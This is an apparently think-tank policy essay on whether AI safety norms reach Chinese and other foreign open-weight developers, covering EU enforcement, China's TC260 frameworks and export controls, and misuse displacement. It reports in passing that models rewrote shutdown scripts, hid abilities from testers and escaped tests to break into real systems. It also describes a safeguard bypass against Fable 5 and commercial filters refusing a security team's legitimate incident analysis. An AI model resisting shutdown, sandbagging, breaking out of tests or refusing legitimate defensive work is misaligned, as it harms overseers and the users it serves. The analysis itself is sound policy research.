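Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou with no staff, bank account or representative in Europe publishes a model that the AI Office classes as a systemic risk.

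Europe has about 450 million consumers, but this gives the EU leverage over the start-up only to the extent that losing access to them would reduce its income. The start-up earns nothing from downloads. It may earn something from Europeans who use its hosted service, and a European partner may be worth more, as when Siemens built Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software. A fine is less of a threat to this start-up than to a European one, because it has no assets in Europe for the Commission to seize. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €50 million could owe up to 30% of them, which might ruin a European start-up.

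Europe also has a lot to lose by excluding the model. Huxiu reports that Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to a DeepSeek model. In June 2026 the American government briefly used export controls to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable 5, which made European companies more interested in models they could run themselves. A regulator that blocked the best Chinese models would take away these companies' main protection against another cut-off.

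The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. That is a small team to supervise the world's most advanced models, though perhaps not hopelessly small if only 5 to 15 developers are involved. The AI Office could test the published weights itself, but it would need the start-up's cooperation to find out what tests took place before release.

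The EU's rules are strict enough to meet Bradford's third condition, and they cover more models and risks than California's or New York's. But they will affect the start-up only if the Commission is willing to act against a model that European companies depend on, and it has not yet had to show that it is.

The fourth condition suits cars better than downloadable models. A driver who stayed in California had to register the car there. European users also seem to meet the condition, since they won't emigrate to get a model, but they can download the start-up's model at home from a Chinese site or get a copy from someone who already has it. The AI Office could probably get Hugging Face, which has an office in Paris, to remove the model, but that would mainly affect businesses that prefer legal software.

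The fifth condition is the most favourable to Europe, at least for the weights. Everyone downloads the same file, so if the start-up removed material on pathogens from its training data to satisfy the AI Office, users in Brazil would get the safer model too. Testing also costs the same whether one market requires it or fifty do. But the start-up can easily limit server filters to European addresses, and it can limit disclosure to Europe by sending the AI Office a report that it does not publish.

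A developer can also split the market through its licence, by excluding Europe. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models do not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta, an American company, has withheld the rights to some Llama models from people and companies based in the EU. Anyone can still obtain the model weights, and the exclusion does not make the model safer. The developer reduces its legal exposure without adopting the safety norm.

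The start-up is therefore most likely to comply if it wants to sell a hosted service or win large European customers. If it only wants as many downloads as possible, European law gives it little reason to change the model.

### Who else is responsible?

If the Commission cannot reach a model's developer, it may turn to someone it can reach, most obviously the model's host. But under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the company that uploads a model to a public repository remains its provider, so Hugging Face does not take over the duty to test a model by storing it. As a hosting service, Hugging Face may have to remove illegal content once someone notifies it, and a model that the AI Office had ordered off the market would arguably count as illegal content.

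Cloud companies are more exposed, because they choose which models to offer and earn money from them. Microsoft began to offer DeepSeek's R1 on Azure, and according to an earlier CSIS article on DeepSeek, a European restriction on data-protection grounds would presumably apply there too. This is an inference, and it concerns privacy law rather than the AI Act. But a restriction would matter commercially to a developer that reaches most of its European business customers through American clouds.

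A European business that builds a product on the model has some duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. It does not normally inherit the developer's duties. Under the guidelines, however, if the developer has clearly excluded the EU, a business that puts the model into a product for the European market counts as the model's provider. A bank that overlooked the EU exclusion in Tencent's licence could face obligations it cannot meet, because it did not train the model and may know little about how Tencent did.

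Modifying a model can also make a business its provider, but generally only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that would be over 3 × 10²⁴, about as much as DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch. The threshold sensibly exempts a hospital that adapts a model to its own records, but it also exempts someone who removes the model's refusals with brief fine-tuning.

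Separately, a new EU directive on product liability lets victims seek compensation for harm from defective software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its product can be liable for the resulting defects. A person injured by a faulty medical product could therefore sue its European seller even if the model inside came from Hangzhou. California's SB 53, by contrast, imposes duties only on developers. The state's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would also have covered companies renting out computing power.

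All of these rules work best when the public uses a model through a legitimate business. If someone downloads a model to design a pathogen, there is no supplier in Europe to sue and no product for a regulator to withdraw. The law can make European companies choose their models more carefully, which may reward developers that publish test results, but it does little to prevent the misuse that frontier safety frameworks are mainly meant to prevent.

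### Have foreign developers changed their conduct?

American companies have made the most visible changes in response to European law. Several signed the Code, and two days before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety work aligned with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). But OpenAI and Anthropic had published safety frameworks in 2023, before the Act was final.

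CSIS doubts that the similarity between European and American rules is a Brussels effect. Many of the same companies, researchers and campaign groups contributed to both. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's SB 1047 and then led part of the drafting of the EU's Code. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the state laws came from a 2023 order by President Biden. Lawmakers therefore largely adopted a norm that companies had already set, and the main effect on those companies is to make it harder for them to abandon their promises. Governments have copied one another more clearly within the United States, where New York adopted California's compute and revenue thresholds.

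Companies were slower to comply where the Act required something they had not already chosen to do. Euractiv reported that many developers published only cursory summaries of their training data, or none. The Commission sent some of its first requests to companies that had not published the summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

DeepSeek has given way to a European regulator at least once, though not over catastrophic risk. In January 2025 it told Italy's data-protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. A year later, the company made binding commitments to Italy's competition authority to warn users more clearly that its chatbot can make things up. Both cases concerned the hosted service, which a regulator can restrict, and clearer warnings are a small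 concession.

The evidence on catastrophic risk is much weaker. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 overlaps with the European Code and appeared four months after enforcement began, but ChinaTechNews reports that its red-line categories come from the Shanghai framework. The Code may have influenced that framework. It would be better evidence if DeepSeek appointed a European representative or signed the Code's safety chapter, neither of which would require it to stop publishing weights.

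Lenovo signed a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content, but the main Chinese model developers did not. Huxiu suggests that they may have held back partly because of their own government. A company that sought European approval too openly might prompt Beijing to restrict exports of its weights, while one that stayed out of the code would face closer scrutiny from Brussels. This argument is speculative, but it would apply at least as strongly to the safety code.

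Mistral suggests that access to the European market may not be enough to make a developer adopt safety norms. It is based in Paris, sells to European customers and signed the full Code, yet the Future of Life Institute's safety index ranked it last of nine companies. This is partly because the institute stopped gathering evidence in June 2026, two months before the Commission could fine anyone. Mistral may also have given the AI Office information that it did not publish. But neither explains Mistral's F for current harms, which depends mostly on outsiders' tests. The EU has far more power over Mistral than over any company in Hangzhou, so Mistral's next few models will be an early test of whether enforcement changes a developer's behavior.

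## Adoption by governments: China's own route

China's government has more power over a developer in Hangzhou than any other government does. It can stop a company there from publishing a model's weights, which regulators in Brussels and Sacramento cannot do. Chinese policymakers have also begun to accept that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, an idea that reached them partly from abroad. They changed the idea as they adopted it, and their version leaves out some of what American and European advocates consider essential.

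### How a foreign norm becomes local

The political scientist Amitav Acharya described this process in *How Ideas Spread* (2004). He thought earlier studies gave too much credit to the foreigners who promoted a norm and too little to the local people who decided what to do with it. His evidence came from two ideas that reached the governments of ASEAN, the South-East Asian regional association, in the 1990s. One was common security, a European idea from the Cold War that rivals are safer if they consult and reassure each other. Local thinkers presented it as an extension of ASEAN's own habit of informal consultation, and the governments set up a regional security forum in 1994. The other idea was that outsiders may sometimes intervene in a country's internal affairs. It contradicted ASEAN's basic rule of non-interference, and the governments did not adopt it.

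Acharya used the term "localisation" for the successful process, in which local actors drop the parts of a foreign norm that do not fit and attach the rest to something people already believe. It works best when the advocates are respected insiders and the norm would strengthen existing institutions. Unlike decoupling, localisation can change what people do, though perhaps not in the way the norm's foreign creators intended.

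The idea of keeping AI under control suited China's existing belief that the state must control technology. In 2019 Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, led work on a set of principles that included making AI safe and controllable. Two years later an advisory body of the science ministry called for AI to remain under human control at all times. The language also helped the idea spread. Tech Policy Press notes that Mandarin generally uses the same word for safety and security, and that "control" in Chinese official speech means more than stopping a rogue machine. A scientist worried about extinction and an official worried about foreign hackers can therefore endorse the same sentence, which makes it harder to tell whether China has adopted the labs' concern about rogue AI or a broader concern about security.

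### The scientists and their association

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of the people involved. Besides Fu Ying, the main figures were Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Yao is the only Turing Award winner in China, and Xi Jinping has publicly praised his work. The award is computing's highest honour. Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the body behind the 2021 principles. Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has briefed the UN Security Council on AI. They were unusually well placed to persuade officials, and at least some were plainly sincere. Yao told a government-backed conference in Shanghai in 2024 that people would certainly be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI.

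These experts and their colleagues had been meeting Western scientists for years. In 2023 some of them signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and others signed a joint letter after a meeting in Oxford. That November Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit, despite considerable objections. At the summit, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that would test advanced models. Several Chinese experts wanted China to have one too. After the Communist Party called for an AI safety supervision system in July 2024, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutes and websites, hoping the government would choose them.

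The China AI Safety and Development Association, which debuted at the Paris summit in February 2025, is a network of existing organisations centred on Tsinghua University. Its main job is to represent China in international discussions. As of mid-2025, Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would test models itself, although members such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT already did. The founders thus adopted the diplomatic role of Britain's AI safety institute but not its most important domestic role, testing models. They also put "development" in the name and admitted a research centre under the industry ministry that had done little work on AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that the centre may be there to speak for industry.

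They also suspect that the government supported the association mainly to gain a place in global discussions. If so, the norm reached China through diplomacy, much as science ministries once spread to newly independent states. But the association also gave a platform to people who believe the risk is real, and their ideas have since appeared in documents that Chinese regulators use.

### Three frameworks in three years

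The most important of those documents come from TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI. It works under the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main internet regulator. TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) compares the first two versions, and *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives a shorter history. The last row of the table follows TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

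| Version | Open models | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Little about their particular risks | AI might one day compete with people for control |
| 2.0 (2025) | Flaws spread to every product built on a model, and criminals can train malicious versions more easily | People should make the final decisions, with emergency shut-offs for extreme situations |
| 3.0 (2026) | Users can remove or weaken safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy | Models may resist shutdown, deceive testers or escape from test environments, and AI may speed up its own improvement |

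In version 2.0 TC260 also told developers to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of their training data, a safeguard that still works after a model is downloaded. The committee proposed almost nothing for open models themselves except closer study of how flaws spread. Version 3.0 describes the problem more clearly. TC260 also objects to closed models, because their developers design the safeguards alone and outsiders cannot easily audit them. American frameworks usually treat the closed service as the safe option, so TC260's criticism of both kinds of model is part of the Chinese adaptation.

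Version 3.0 also lists what people who download and use open models must not do, according to an interview with the state broadcaster in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Chinese authorities can watch for such conduct at home but have no comparable way to find a user in Brazil, so restricting users is a poor substitute for the developer choosing not to publish the model.

None of the three versions is law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may still use version 3.0 as a benchmark when they supervise companies. The frameworks can also lead to binding rules. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and within another nine months standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited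 organisations to help write a standard for grading risks by how intelligent a system is, what it does and how many people use it. This pace is quick by international standards, but labelling was the easy part because it suits a government that wants to police information and costs developers very little.

China also has ethics reviews, which start earlier than its content rules for public services. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, the 2023 ethics rules require reviews of certain kinds of AI during research and development. In principle, a committee could therefore stop a project before there was a model to release. But outside experts must give a second opinion mainly on AI projects that could sway public opinion, strongly affect people's behaviour or make highly autonomous decisions in dangerous settings. A general-purpose model that has detailed information about pathogens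 does not clearly fall into any of these categories.

In October 2025 China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. It commits the government to improving ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety oversight, but does not specify which tests developers must run. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says the regulator has not rushed to write new binding rules since those on generative AI, and instead maintains its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

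### Why Beijing favours open weights

The Chinese government had strong reasons to support open-weight models before it began to worry about them. The first was a shortage of computing power. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% as much as America. In 2025 China's largest technology companies together invested less than $40 billion in AI, while the four largest American ones invested at least $350 billion. A company that publishes its weights gets free improvements from developers around the world. Some users can also run the model on their own chips, which leaves the company more of its chips for training the next model.

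Domestic chipmakers also benefit, because they can tune their hardware to a model when they have its weights. They need the help, since by Liang's estimate it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Ministries, banks and the army can run a downloaded model offline on secret data, and no company can cut them off. Abroad, open weights attract users who would not trust a Chinese online service. A product director at Z.AI said that Americans "just don't accept your API", the connection through which a customer's software uses a hosted model.

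Hardly any of these benefits depend on a model being able to explain how to make nerve agents, so the government could insist on removing that ability without giving up its strategy. Hacking ability is harder to give up, both for the commercial reasons that also apply to American companies and because Chinese officials want it for defence. ChinaTechNews reports that Chinese officials see restricted American models such as Anthropic's Mythos as a threat to national security. Officials who fear an attack using a closed foreign model may well conclude that China needs stronger open ones.

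Chinese scholars have proposed tiered rules as a compromise. DeepSeek's levels resemble the three-tier plan that Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, presented in May 2026 at a discussion held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. Under Chen's plan, developers would file paperwork even for basic open models, and frontier models would face export controls as well as a security review. The top tier is "core" technology that affects national security, which developers could publish only within strict limits, if at all. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in software.

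Huang's list is much closer to the if-then commitments in frontier safety frameworks than Chen's tiers are. Chen's tiers depend on how important a technology is to the state, so a useful but harmless breakthrough might be kept secret while a dangerous but commonplace model went unrestricted. By late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the tiers to the general public, but Cheung and Wang stress that the tiers were not yet in legislation.

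### What the export controls cover

Part of Chen's middle tier appeared on 16 October 2026, when two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The 23 AI technologies among them involve models, agents and computing clusters. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities.

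The exemptions matter as much as the list. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, sets out how the rules would treat each way of reaching a foreign user:

- A foreigner who uses a Chinese model through a website, an app or an API is outside the controls, even if the model contains restricted technology.
- A company that wants to deploy such a model on servers abroad is inside them.
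- New open-source releases, and data centres that Chinese companies run overseas, can use a simpler licensing procedure.
- Technology that is already public, through an open-source release or an academic paper, is exempt.

The controls therefore favour hosted services over downloads, as American safety frameworks do, but the distinction makes more sense as a way to keep valuable technology in China than as a safety measure. The Commerce Ministry did mention malicious software that threatens critical infrastructure. If that were its only concern, however, a blanket exemption for online access would be hard to explain, because a criminal can also misuse a hosted model with weak filters. The exemption for public technology is realistic, since nobody can recall GLM-5.3.

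Whatever their purpose, the controls would give officials a checkpoint before weights become public. So far the checkpoint looks easy to pass. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers on 16 October, before the rules were final. On 22 October an account with ties to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Six days would be very little time to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and the announcement gives no indication of such testing. Concordia AI headlined its analysis of the controls "not the end of open weight". However, even a lenient licence requirement gives Beijing a new option, because officials can make it stricter without a new law.

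### Waiting for an American accident

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, argues in Tech Policy Press that Beijing can be patient. The leading American models are ahead, so if AI does something unexpected and dangerous, it will probably happen to the Americans first. Chinese officials could then block the next open release, or learn from the American response and demand specific safeguards. Webster doesn't expect Beijing to close China's models for fear of dissidents, because the government already monitors its internet closely and the strongest models can need millions of dollars of hardware. He thinks Beijing would worry much more about a catastrophe that the world blamed on a Chinese model, given the recriminations over COVID-19.

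TC260's work suggests that Chinese officials do learn in this way. Version 3.0 has a panel on models that rewrote shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or escaped a test and broke into real systems to improve their scores. The panel doesn't name any company, but the last example closely matches the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face two months earlier.

The objection is that a government cannot undo the release of a model's weights. CNAS points out that tests of dangerous capabilities are unreliable, so officials will sometimes misjudge an open model, which will then spread worldwide. The government may also act too late. Suppose an American model gains a dangerous ability on 1 January and causes an incident on 1 March, and Beijing takes two months to investigate and issue an order. The order would come two months before the equivalent Chinese release if Chinese open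 models are six months behind, as Webster assumes, but a month after it if they are three months behind.

Waiting for an incident is a reasonable way for Beijing to handle loss of control, as long as American models stay ahead, but it is risky for biological weapons. A model could escape its developer's control at an American company first, and the world might hear about it. But the filters on a closed service may prevent the kind of misuse that Beijing is waiting to see. An American model could be capable of helping to make a pathogen for a year without anyone succeeding in using it that way, and the first proof of the danger might then come from a Chinese model that someone had downloaded and retrained.

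### How high a priority?

Chinese leaders were giving AI risk more attention by the end of 2026. Xi closed his speech at the Shanghai AI conference in July by calling for better safeguards against loss of control. In September, TC260 wrote version 3.0 under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance and called in its opening principles for prompt action against risks to human survival. Sheehan and Singer report that Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, had already credited version 2.0 with bringing existential risks into Chinese policy.

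AI also became a regular subject of talks with the United States. Donald Trump visited China in May, and Xi visited Washington in September. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that after the second meeting the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), when the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without describing any, while the Chinese account repeated that AI must always remain under human control.

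The incident channel may be the most useful of these results, because much of what goes wrong with advanced AI happens inside companies, and Beijing can learn from American accidents only if it hears about them in time. But neither government agreed to slow down. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed a coordinated slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering", and state media called it a Cold War tactic. Chinese officials have accepted the part of the norm about keeping control but rejected the part about stopping, which Chinese companies also left out of their 2024 commitments.

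There is plenty of evidence that catastrophic risk still ranks low in China. TC260 calls innovation and development the first priority in the opening paragraphs of version 3.0, and says that agreed standards for catastrophic risk still need research. *AI Safety in China* reports that in late 2025 a large state-affiliated think tank rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. The same think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Sheehan and Singer observed that control of political content had driven almost all of China's binding rules on AI, and did not expect that to change. Their assessment is a year old, but version 3.0 is no more binding than its predecessor, and for now Chinese developers have more to fear from regulators for publishing a politically embarrassing model than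 a dangerous one.

In his interview, Wen said companies have reason to follow version 3.0 because regulators will measure them against it and customers will trust them more. Both are reasons to comply with whatever officials check. If officials check for banned political content and ignore pathogens, a company that treats safety as compliance will work on political content. The same attitude could help if officials' priorities changed, because these companies have years of practice testing models to satisfy the state.

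### Rules that travel with models

So far the norm has mostly moved from west to east, but China also wants to export its own rules. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises to help developing countries catch up in AI. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier to offer loans. The new organization mainly offers access to models, and much of that access already exists. Qwen alone has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, and Singapore's national AI programme has built a model on it.

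Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects countries that adopt these models to accept the standards that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than exporting rules alone. TC260 names the new organisation as a place to align governance rules and technical standards. The United States has left China fairly free to shape international rules. A White House official told the UN Security Council in 2025 that the United States would reject any attempt at centralised international control of AI.

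Zhang is right that some rules spread with the model itself. Whatever a Chinese developer trains into the weights reaches every user, including political restrictions, refusals and gaps in knowledge about weapons. If Beijing required developers to remove dangerous material before release, users in other countries would get the safer model without their own governments doing anything. But procedures such as ethics reviews, filings and inspections do not spread with the model, and anyone who downloads it can retrain it. Singapore writes its own rules on AI while it builds on Qwen, so using a Chinese model evidently does not commit a government to Chinese regulation.

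The organisation could do more by teaching officials to test models and giving them the software to do it, much as Britain's free testing tools influenced the Shanghai laboratory. What officials learned would depend on which risks Chinese standards emphasise, and a ministry that copied China's current practice would learn mostly about content control and little about pathogens.

### South Korea, the Emirates and India

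Other governments have adopted different parts of the norm, and South Korea came closest to the European approach. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and places safety duties on developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold California uses. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Few if any Korean models are large enough to qualify, so the law has so far required little of companies like Naver.

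The United Arab Emirates has no comparable law. G42's safety framework stems more from the company's dependence on American technology than from regulation. In 2024 G42 gave up Chinese hardware and investments, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it under security assurances backed by the US and UAE governments. A developer that needs American chips has good reason to look like a responsible partner, whatever its own government requires, but Chinese developers are not offered a similar deal.

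In January 2025, India announced a safety institute that, like China's, is a network of existing organisations. Singer and colleagues note that the announcement did not mention that advanced AI might be hard to control. India thus set up the institution but left out catastrophic risks. China's association covers those risks but leaves testing to its members, which have no general power to stop a release. China's choice matters more for now, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models in the world, while no Indian company is a frontier developer.

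## Displacement of users, developers and misuse

Anyone a closed service turns away can try a Chinese open-weight model instead. Safeguards at the leading American companies still reduce harm if most of the people they block give up or do worse with the alternative.

### How much misuse comes back

The leakage rate, L, is the risk a norm adds outside its coverage divided by the risk it removes within it. If safeguards remove risk R at the covered developers, total risk falls by R × (1 − L), so the norm lowers total risk only if L is below 1.

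Suppose 100 people would succeed in misusing a closed model that had no safeguards. Safeguards cut that to 10, so R is 90. Of the 90 people blocked, 54 (60%) switch to an open model, and half of those, 27, succeed. L is therefore 27 ÷ 90, or 0.3, and total misuse is 10 + 27 = 37 cases. The closed model's developer would record a 90% reduction in misuse, but the true reduction is 63%.

In this example, L is the share of blocked users who switch multiplied by the share of switchers who succeed. Both shares are likely to rise as the open model catches up, because a better model attracts more users and works for more of them.

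| Open model | Blocked users who switch | Switchers who succeed | Cases that return | L | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 40% | 25% | 9 | 0.1 | 19 |
| Some months behind | 60% | 50% | 27 | 0.3 | 37 |
| Almost level | 80% | 75% | 54 | 0.6 | 64 |
| Level, and everyone switches | 100% | 100% | 90 | 1.0 | 100 |

The safeguards work equally well in every row, and the company would report the same 10 cases each time.

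L could exceed 1 if strict filters annoyed so many paying customers that their spending funded a better open model instead, which then attracted criminals who would never have risked using a monitored service. L could also be negative if open developers copied the covered companies' tests and made their own models safer. The example also counts every case as equally harmful. Skilled attackers are probably the most likely to succeed with an open model, and they can do the most damage, so a count of cases may understate how much harm returns.

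### What happened with carbon and pollution

For decades, economists have estimated the same ratio for climate policy. If a carbon tax cuts emissions by 100 tonnes at home and causes them to rise by 14 tonnes abroad, the leakage rate is 14%. Branger and Quirion (2014) found this average rate when they pooled 25 studies in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage?* Most estimates lay between 5% and 25%, and the average fell to 6% if the country also taxed the carbon in its imports.

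Those figures come from simulations, and studies of actual policies have reached mixed results. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no sign that Europe's carbon market had shifted production abroad. But permits were cheap for years, and the industries most exposed to foreign competition got many of them free, so the study tested a fairly mild rule. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) found that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol imported about 8% more carbon, in the form of goods, from countries without them.

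A related idea is that dirty industries move to "pollution havens" with weak rules. Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed the evidence in 2017 and judged the effects of environmental rules on competitiveness to be generally small. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites this finding in defence of AI regulation. The effects can still be large in particular industries when the average is small. Hanna (2010) found that American multinationals subject to stricter clean-air rules increased their output abroad by 9%. After the United States tightened its limit on airborne lead in 2009, more of its used car batteries went to Mexico for recycling. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022) found that more babies near the Mexican plants were then born with low birth weight.

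The comparison suggests that AI users would move more readily than AI developers. Steelmakers stay put partly because mills are expensive to move and steel is heavy to ship. AI users can switch models in an afternoon, so leakage among them could easily be higher than 14%. Frontier developers are more like steelmakers because they depend on scarce staff, data centres and large customers.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

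In June 2026, the US government unintentionally tested how users respond when a leading model disappears. On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a few security partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. That Friday, the government ordered the company to withhold both models from all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

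The US government ordered the suspension of access to Fable 5 because researchers at Amazon reported that they had got past its safeguards and had it identify some software flaws. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter, and access returned the next day. Meanwhile, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

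Z.AI announced GLM-5.2 on the Saturday, one day after the order, and promised to publish the weights later that week. Its shares rose 32.8% on the Monday, according to Chang's *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*. The order cannot have caused the release, because developers need months to build a model like GLM-5.2, although commentators soon linked the two events and said Washington had handed customers to China. At most, the order influenced the date of the announcement and how much attention the model got.

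The usual evidence for displacement is traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, calculates that Anthropic's share of the traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% in the last week of June, while Z.AI's rose from zero to 6.7%. The post concludes that Z.AI's GLM models took share from Anthropic.

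That conclusion is too strong for the data. Anthropic had 19.1% of a smaller total in the week before Fable 5 came out, so its traffic at the end of June was still roughly a fifth higher than before the release. The post's daily figures also imply that Z.AI started with between 1% and 2% of traffic, not zero, from an older model. Google and DeepSeek also lost share over the month, although nobody had suspended their models. A good new model at a low price would probably have gained users even without a suspension.

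Lower prices had been drawing customers to Chinese models for months. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that these models have accounted for more than 30% of OpenRouter's traffic every week since 8 February, up from an average of 11% in 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that a million tokens of output cost $50 from Fable, $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and $0.87 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro. In one week of July, Chinese models handled 57% of the tokens that American firms used on OpenRouter. OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, so these shares are weak evidence about companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

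*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) gives better evidence of what Fable users did. It tracked the software changes proposed on GitHub by 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can label each proposed change with the model that helped write it. In those three days, 82.3% of these programmers' labelled changes had a Fable 5 label. During the suspension, 74.6% had a label for Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-best model. After Fable 5 returned, only 26.9% had a Fable 5 label, perhaps because Anthropic had limited how much subscribers could use it.

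Most of the work that remained visible went to the nearest substitute from the same company, but Hua's labels cover only Claude Code and would miss any jobs a programmer did with GLM-5.2 in another tool. The programmers had little reason to look further, since the share of their changes that projects accepted within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it, which could be chance. Criminals have more reason than ordinary programmers to look elsewhere, because the next model from the same company probably has filters too.

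The order also probably removed little risk. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that several weaker ones, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify them all. Every model it tested could reproduce the single working attack. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, the risk removed was close to zero, and even a little misuse displaced to open models would have pushed L above 1.

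Hosting companies may still supervise customers who switch to a Chinese model. Many of these customers use the model through hosts that keep their data in the United States, according to WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. Such a host could filter requests and close accounts, much as Anthropic does. The same norm would then apply to the host's customers, but not to people who run the model themselves.

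### A defender who was locked out

In July 2026, safeguards on commercial models led Hugging Face to use an open model while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Its security team had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team tried commercial models first, but real attack commands in the log triggered the models' filters. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

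The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. This also kept the stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", but advised other companies to set up a capable model on their own machines before they need it.

Anthropic says it deliberately sets its filters to block some probably harmless requests, so that a user who gets slightly past them still cannot reach anything dangerous. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The filter it added to satisfy the government blocks the bypass from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also interrupts more ordinary programming. It is unknown whether that filter stopped Hugging Face, and the refusals by Opus suggest that the problem was broader.

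Hugging Face's switch added no misuse, so it does not count towards L. But it strengthens the market for open models, because security teams that follow the company's advice will want the most capable model they can download. Closed developers could keep some of these customers by approving security teams for less restricted access, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. However, a company that suffers a break-in before enrolling is unlikely to have time to wait for approval.

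### Do strict rules drive developers abroad?

Governments often hear that AI companies will leave if the rules are too strict. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) describes the fear that developers could relocate to "regulatory havens" and suggests that governments share testing standards to reduce the risk. In the best-known threat to leave, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI later signed the EU's Code of Practice.

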